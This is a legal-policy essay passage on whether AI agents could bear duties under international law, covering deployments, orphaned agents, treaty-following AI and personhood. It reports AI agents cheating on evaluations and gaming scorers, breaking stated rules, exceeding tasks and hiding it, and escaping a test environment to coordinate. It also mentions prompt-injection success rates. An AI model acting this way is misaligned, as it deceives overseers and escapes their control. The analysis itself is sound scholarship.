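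Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and its older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The rates for the four open-weight models in the test were between 16.6 and 44.1 percent.

These figures are rough. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If that means about 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated only once. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, has a likely range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Most importantly, cheating at a task is not the same as breaking the law. An agent that tampers with a test score might still refuse to break into a hospital, and an agent with a clean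 record might break into one if a determined criminal retrained it.

Other tests come closer to the legal question because the model is told what is prohibited. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if its rules explicitly forbid it or it goes outside the task's scope. It did not prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. Both models had received the rules but failed to follow them.

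The wording of a rule affects how often AI models obey it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no instruction about cheating, models cheated in 33.0 percent of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Instructions that listed the forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and cheating increased in four models under the warning. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. Each model attempted each exercise only once under each set of instructions, so the results for single models are less reliable than the overall drop.

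Incidents outside such tests support the same conclusion. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list maintained by the AI evaluation group METR, has 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to hide that it had done so. The list cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident in the same period.

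A few breaches do not show that an entity is unable to comply. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that a group whose members commit crimes can still be a party to a conflict, and a 0.8 percent breach rate would be very low for a militia. The best agents can therefore probably follow a simple prohibition well enough for a duty to make sense.

But a militia's discipline comes from its own commanders, while an agent's comes mostly from the company that trained it. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Claude Opus 5.5. The developer can change those numbers, so it is the natural addressee of a rule about them.

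### Ten thousand copies

Suppose a freight company runs an agent as 10,000 copies of one hosted model. Each copy handles a different set of shipments and keeps its own notes. Several copies break into a hospital's network to read its schedule and learn when it can accept a delivery of medicine. Which entity broke the rule?

The most workable bearer of the duty is the deployment, meaning the account, instructions, credentials and logs that tie the 10,000 copies together. If the duty fell on the model, meaning the parameters that all the copies share, it would also cover thousands of unrelated customers and make a bakery's bookkeeping agent party to the break-in. If it fell on each copy, there might be nothing left to hold to account, because a copy may finish its work and disappear within minutes. A court could identify the deployment, but it would also find that the freight company had set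 up every part of it.

The number of copies also affects how strict the duty can be. If each copy did one task, about 80 of the 10,000 would cheat at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, and about 410 at Claude Fable 5.2's. Rates in ordinary use may well be lower than in scenarios that testers designed to reveal cheating, but even a rate of one in a thousand would mean ten cheats. If the duty were never to break a rule, the agent would breach it almost at once, so a workable duty would have to concern the overall rate of violations or the precautions taken.

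The copies may also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

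Vaid's results suggest that showing agents a punished offense can teach them how to commit it, whereas an officer who punishes a looter in front of the troops expects to deter the rest. The freight company would do better to remove the offending work from the shared record before other copies could see it. Deleting the copies that committed the offense would achieve little by itself, because new copies would start from the same parameters.

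### A model replaced overnight

Suppose the freight company switches its agent from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money. The agent keeps its name, login credentials, instructions and notes, and the company's customers notice nothing. But the agent's cheating rate on Gray Swan's test rises from 1 in 125 to more than 3 in 5.

States and companies keep their obligations through complete changes of personnel. A new government inherits its predecessor's treaties, and a company with a new board still owes its old debts. The agent could likewise be the same addressee on Monday, after the company changed its model, as long as a register assigns duties to the account and not the model. The identity problem is therefore solvable. But the agent could follow the rule nearly every time on Sunday and mostly could not on Monday, because of a change the company made and the agent had no say in.

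Penalties are harder to carry over when an agent's model is replaced. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that a few writers would put robots on trial and punish them by reprogramming or, in extreme cases, destruction. If a freight company's agent commits a break-in and the company then replaces the model for unrelated reasons, reprogramming would correct a model that had no part in the break-in. A company could also avoid the penalty deliberately by changing models before the trial.

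### The agent whose operator has gone

In the freight company case, a duty on the agent seems redundant because the company can answer for what the agent does. In the third test case, the small firm behind the agent has dissolved, and the agent, running on its own copy of an open-weight model, keeps attacking hospitals. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, reports that Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a system an "orphan AI". They distinguish it from an "escaped AI", which acts beyond the control of an owner who still exists.

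The orphan is fairly easy to identify while it uses one account, one set of credentials and one store of notes. If it copies itself to a second set of servers and the two copies diverge, the problem of the 10,000 copies returns, this time with no company linking them.

Receiving the rule is difficult for an agent. A court could send it an email, but a well-designed agent should ignore commands in incoming messages, because criminals hide false instructions there. Such attacks are common, and some models resist them badly. Faisal gives a success rate of 94.3 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An agent that obeys a judge's email would probably also obey a forged one. It would need a way to verify that a message came from a court, and someone would need to have built that in before the operator disappeared.

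Whether the orphaned agent can follow the rule depends on its model. The relevant figures, 16.6 to 44.1 percent, are for open-weight models and apply only if nobody has retrained the copy.

An orphaned agent, one whose firm has been dissolved, is least able to answer for a breach. It has access to money, but the account belonged to the firm. In England, for example, the property of a dissolved company passes to the Crown, so the agent would be spending the government's money. Brensing reports that Hadfield and Koh have suggested agents could have legal personhood if they held assets in their own name that a court could seize, but an orphaned agent has no such assets.

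*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes an older legal procedure, the action brought against a thing, as in the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. The procedure let a court decide who was entitled to the casks even if the owners were unknown or absent. The decision bound everyone with an interest in the casks, though nobody thought the casks themselves had duties.

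The same approach could work here. A court in the state where the servers are located could order the cloud company to suspend the agent, and could freeze the account and invite the hospitals to claim against the balance. The hospitals might recover little, but imposing a duty on the agent would not increase that amount, because the money would come from the same account.

### The tests applied to the agent

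An agent could meet many of the criteria in the control and function tests, sometimes more easily than a company could. The criteria it would not meet differ from test to test.

Agents already come closest to meeting the organization requirement. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them, which should have had no contact with one another, used an unauthorized message board to trade over 70,000 posts on how to fool the benchmark's scorer. Such communication would be useful to an armed group, but the tribunal also wanted leaders who could make members obey the rules. Vaid's findings suggest that agents pass on violations more readily than discipline. A system in which one supervising agent could halt the rest might meet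 the leadership requirement too. Common Article 3 would still not apply without protracted armed violence, and states wrote it for parties made up of people.

Control of territory is a much more distant prospect. An agent can lock a hospital out of its own computers, but the police can still enter the building and switch off the machines. An agent might one day control a town in fact by running a militia's checkpoints and armed drones, but the militia would still have driven out the government and would owe duties to the inhabitants. That would change only if the militia's members left and the drones kept patrolling, leaving an orphan agent with weapons. The inhabitants would then need protection as badly as anyone under rebel rule, but imposing a duty on the drones would not protect them.

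Autonomous agents already control the conduct of others. One agent can instruct hundreds more and hire people for errands through online marketplaces. Such control matters in international law only if the controller already has an obligation that the conduct breaches, and agents have no international obligations.

A legislature could easily give an agent a public function by making its decisions on benefit claims final. Under Article 5, its refusals of claims would then be acts of the state, and the agent would acquire no duty of its own, just as a private prison company acquires none.

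States could also give an agent powers by treaty. The five governments with a joint laboratory might agree that an agent, rather than their council, will decide which hospitals get access to the laboratory's models, and promise to respect its decisions. By the reasoning of the 1949 *Reparation* opinion, the agent might then also have any other powers it needed for that job, such as the power to demand records from applicants. An agent could pass this test more completely than any of the others, because it requires only that states agree. But conferred powers do not by themselves bring duties toward outsiders. A hospital that the agent wrongly turned away would complain to the laboratory or the five governments, which have the money and lawyers to deal with a claim.

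### Agents that refuse to break the law

Some lawyers want to build obedience to law directly into agents. In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed law-following AI, in which developers would design agents to refuse unlawful instructions. *Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to international law. A treaty-following agent does what its principal (the person or body giving it instructions) asks, unless the act would violate a particular treaty.

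Suppose two rival states agree not to use AI agents against each other's hospitals, and each builds the treaty into the agents it deploys. An intelligence officer in one state tells an agent to search the records of a hospital in the other for a dissident's address. The agent compares the instruction with the treaty and refuses.

Placing duties directly on AI agents would appeal to states because they could trust each other with less inspection. To check compliance with an ordinary treaty on AI agents, a state might have to read the instructions a rival's intelligence service gives its agents, which no service would allow. If the agents refuse prohibited instructions, the state needs to know only that the service uses such agents. That is still hard to verify, because the service could keep unrestricted agents elsewhere.

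The idea has some precedent in industry. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, developers already train models to follow written constitutions, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on data that includes the norms of humanitarian law.

In the treaty version, the duty does not fall on the agent. *Treaty-Following AI* expressly avoids making agents into "duty-bearing" legal actors and calls personhood for them superfluous and potentially counterproductive. It would attribute their acts to the states that deploy them. The treaty binds the state, and the agent is the means by which the state complies. Similarly, a device that limits a truck's speed does not give the truck a duty to drive slowly.

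Unlike such a device, an agent has to interpret the rule, for example by deciding whether a dental clinic counts as a hospital. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the usual rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up a special body to settle disputed meanings. It also lists agents looking for loopholes as a risk, and the tests described above give reason to take that risk seriously.

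The law-following version comes closer to placing a duty on the agent. Brensing describes O'Keefe and colleagues as treating agents as "legal actors" that have duties to refuse unlawful instructions. But if such an agent breaks the law, it has no money to pay compensation, so the injured person must still seek it from the developer or operator. Calling the requirement the agent's duty specifies what the agent should refuse to do but makes no one responsible for a breach.

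A standard of conduct for agents can be useful even if the agents bear no responsibility. Many laws depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear how to apply them to software. Legislators have avoided this problem by placing duties on the developer and defining them by reference to the agent's behavior. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both refer to conduct by an AI model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

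Law-following AI is therefore best understood as a design duty on developers and on whoever deploys the agent. States could add a sentence to the sample treaty article prohibiting developers from offering an agent that fails an agreed test of whether it refuses the listed attacks. The test would have to allow some failures, since even the best agents sometimes fail. It would have to examine training as well as instructions, because Kouremetis found that instructions alone left a quarter of the cheating in place.

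*Treaty-Following AI* covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work. It would not apply to the orphan agent, which no state deployed. A developer could build the same restraint into an open-weight model before release, but anyone who downloaded the model could try to remove it with further training.

### Personhood for AI systems

Much of the debate about agents concerns legal personhood in domestic law, where a person is anything that can hold rights and duties. Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for granting personhood. The instrumental reason is convenience, as when the law lets a company own property and be sued in its own name. The inherent reason is moral worth, which is why every human being is a legal person.

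Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and none should for now. He thinks the comparison with companies, seemingly the obvious precedent, fails because a company is a collection of people to whom its decisions can be traced. As for whether AI systems merit personality because of their inherent qualities, he finds no evidence that any current system is conscious, but would reconsider if a future one demonstrated consciousness, empathy and accountability.

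Alexander, Simon and Pinard make a similar distinction with different consequences. The law creates a *fictional* person, such as a company, but only recognizes a *non-fictional* person, such as a human being, who already exists. International bodies call that recognition legal identity. In most states it automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery.

Legal identity would give agents much more than duties. If an agent had a right to life and freedom from slavery, a freight company could not own it, copy it 10,000 times and then delete it. Alexander and colleagues consider such personhood only for future systems that are advanced and "suitably individuated", and a swarm of short-lived copies looks like a poor candidate. Fictional personhood avoids these difficulties because a legislature can choose which rights and duties to attach. But Alexander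 and colleagues point out that when the law makes a river a person, the person is an organization of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. The same would probably be true of an agent.

Brensing, an independent researcher, proposes limited personhood for AI systems as a precaution, arguing that societies should have institutions ready before systems become highly autonomous and that nobody can yet tell whether they might be conscious. An AI system would act through an operating company with a defined purpose, and humans would control a holding company above it. A pilot with European limited companies is under development. Brensing stresses that the proposal settles only who can sign contracts and pay damages, not whether the system deserves moral concern.

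If the pilot succeeds, the operating company will, like any other small company, have almost no direct duties under international law. Domestic personhood would give the agent an address and a bank account, but states would still have to write an international rule for it.

Argentina has the most prominent official plan. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft law to create a new type of company for businesses that AI operates, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (Pollio, 2026) describes it as giving legal status to enterprises that AI runs entirely. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, so the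 label "non-human" overstates the change.

The plan was still only a bill on 27 September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) carried a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in which experts said it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity". El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that Milei promised AI companies "limited liability" that same week in New York, at the UN and to business audiences. That promise is hard to reconcile with a promoter whose liability is unlimited, unless he meant it for other investors or for a later version of the text.

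The bill could affect other countries. Chesterman expects that if one state gave AI systems some form of legal personality, others would probably recognize it, much as they recognize foreign companies. An AI-run company formed in Buenos Aires could then do business abroad. One of Chesterman's options is an international charter to stop a single jurisdiction from deciding for everyone whether AI systems have legal personality.

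Another of Chesterman's options is for states to legislate that only humans and their institutions can be persons. In the United States, Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024. Both laws also exclude animals and natural features. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property. Such laws would not prevent states from imposing treaty duties on agents, since international duties do not depend on domestic personhood. But a ban on owning property would leave no remedy for breaches of those duties, because an agent that owns nothing cannot pay for the damage it causes.

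### Shielding the makers

The main objection to giving agents their own duties is that this would protect the people behind them. Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. After a crash, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, although the car owns nothing. Brensing reports a similar warning by LoPucki, who argued in 2017 that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and conceal illegal business.

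If an agent alone is liable for the harm it causes, its victims could recover very little. Suppose a firm gives an agent an account with $10,000 and the agent does $3 million of damage to a hospital. The hospital recovers a third of one percent of its loss. The firm loses its deposit and can start another agent the next day.

Supporters can reply that the agent's duty would add to the firm's liability without replacing it, just as a soldier's conviction for a war crime does not release the soldier's state from responsibility under international law. This answers the objection as long as the law clearly states that the firm remains liable. However, the agent's duty would then have little purpose, because if the hospital can recover everything from a solvent firm, it has no need to sue the agent as well.

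A second reply is to make sure the agent has money, through a minimum deposit or compulsory insurance like that of an oil tanker. This would help victims a good deal. But the duty to insure a tanker falls on its owner, and the duty to insure an agent would likewise fall on its operator.

Others rely on a human guarantor. Argentina's bill gives the promoter unlimited liability, and Brensing's scheme uses a human-controlled holding company. Both would probably work while the guarantor is solvent and within reach of a court. The separate legal person then serves mainly as an accounting device. This has some value because a court could see from the operating company's books what the agent had earned, spent and signed, without separating those records from the firm's other business.

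The objection seems weakest when an agent has no operator, since nobody is left to shield from liability. But a firm that expected trouble could dissolve on purpose, and if the law then treated the agent as the responsible party, the firm's former owners could easily avoid their debts.

Chesterman suggests code that is traceable to its makers, strict oversight duties, and financial security against possible harm. These measures fit this case better than personhood does. Before an operator launches an agent that can pay its own bills, states could require the operator to deposit money, name someone with the power to stop the agent, and authorize the cloud company to suspend it if that person disappears. States could also set up a fund like the one for oil spills, paid for by developers and cloud companies, to compensate the hospitals when the deposit runs out.
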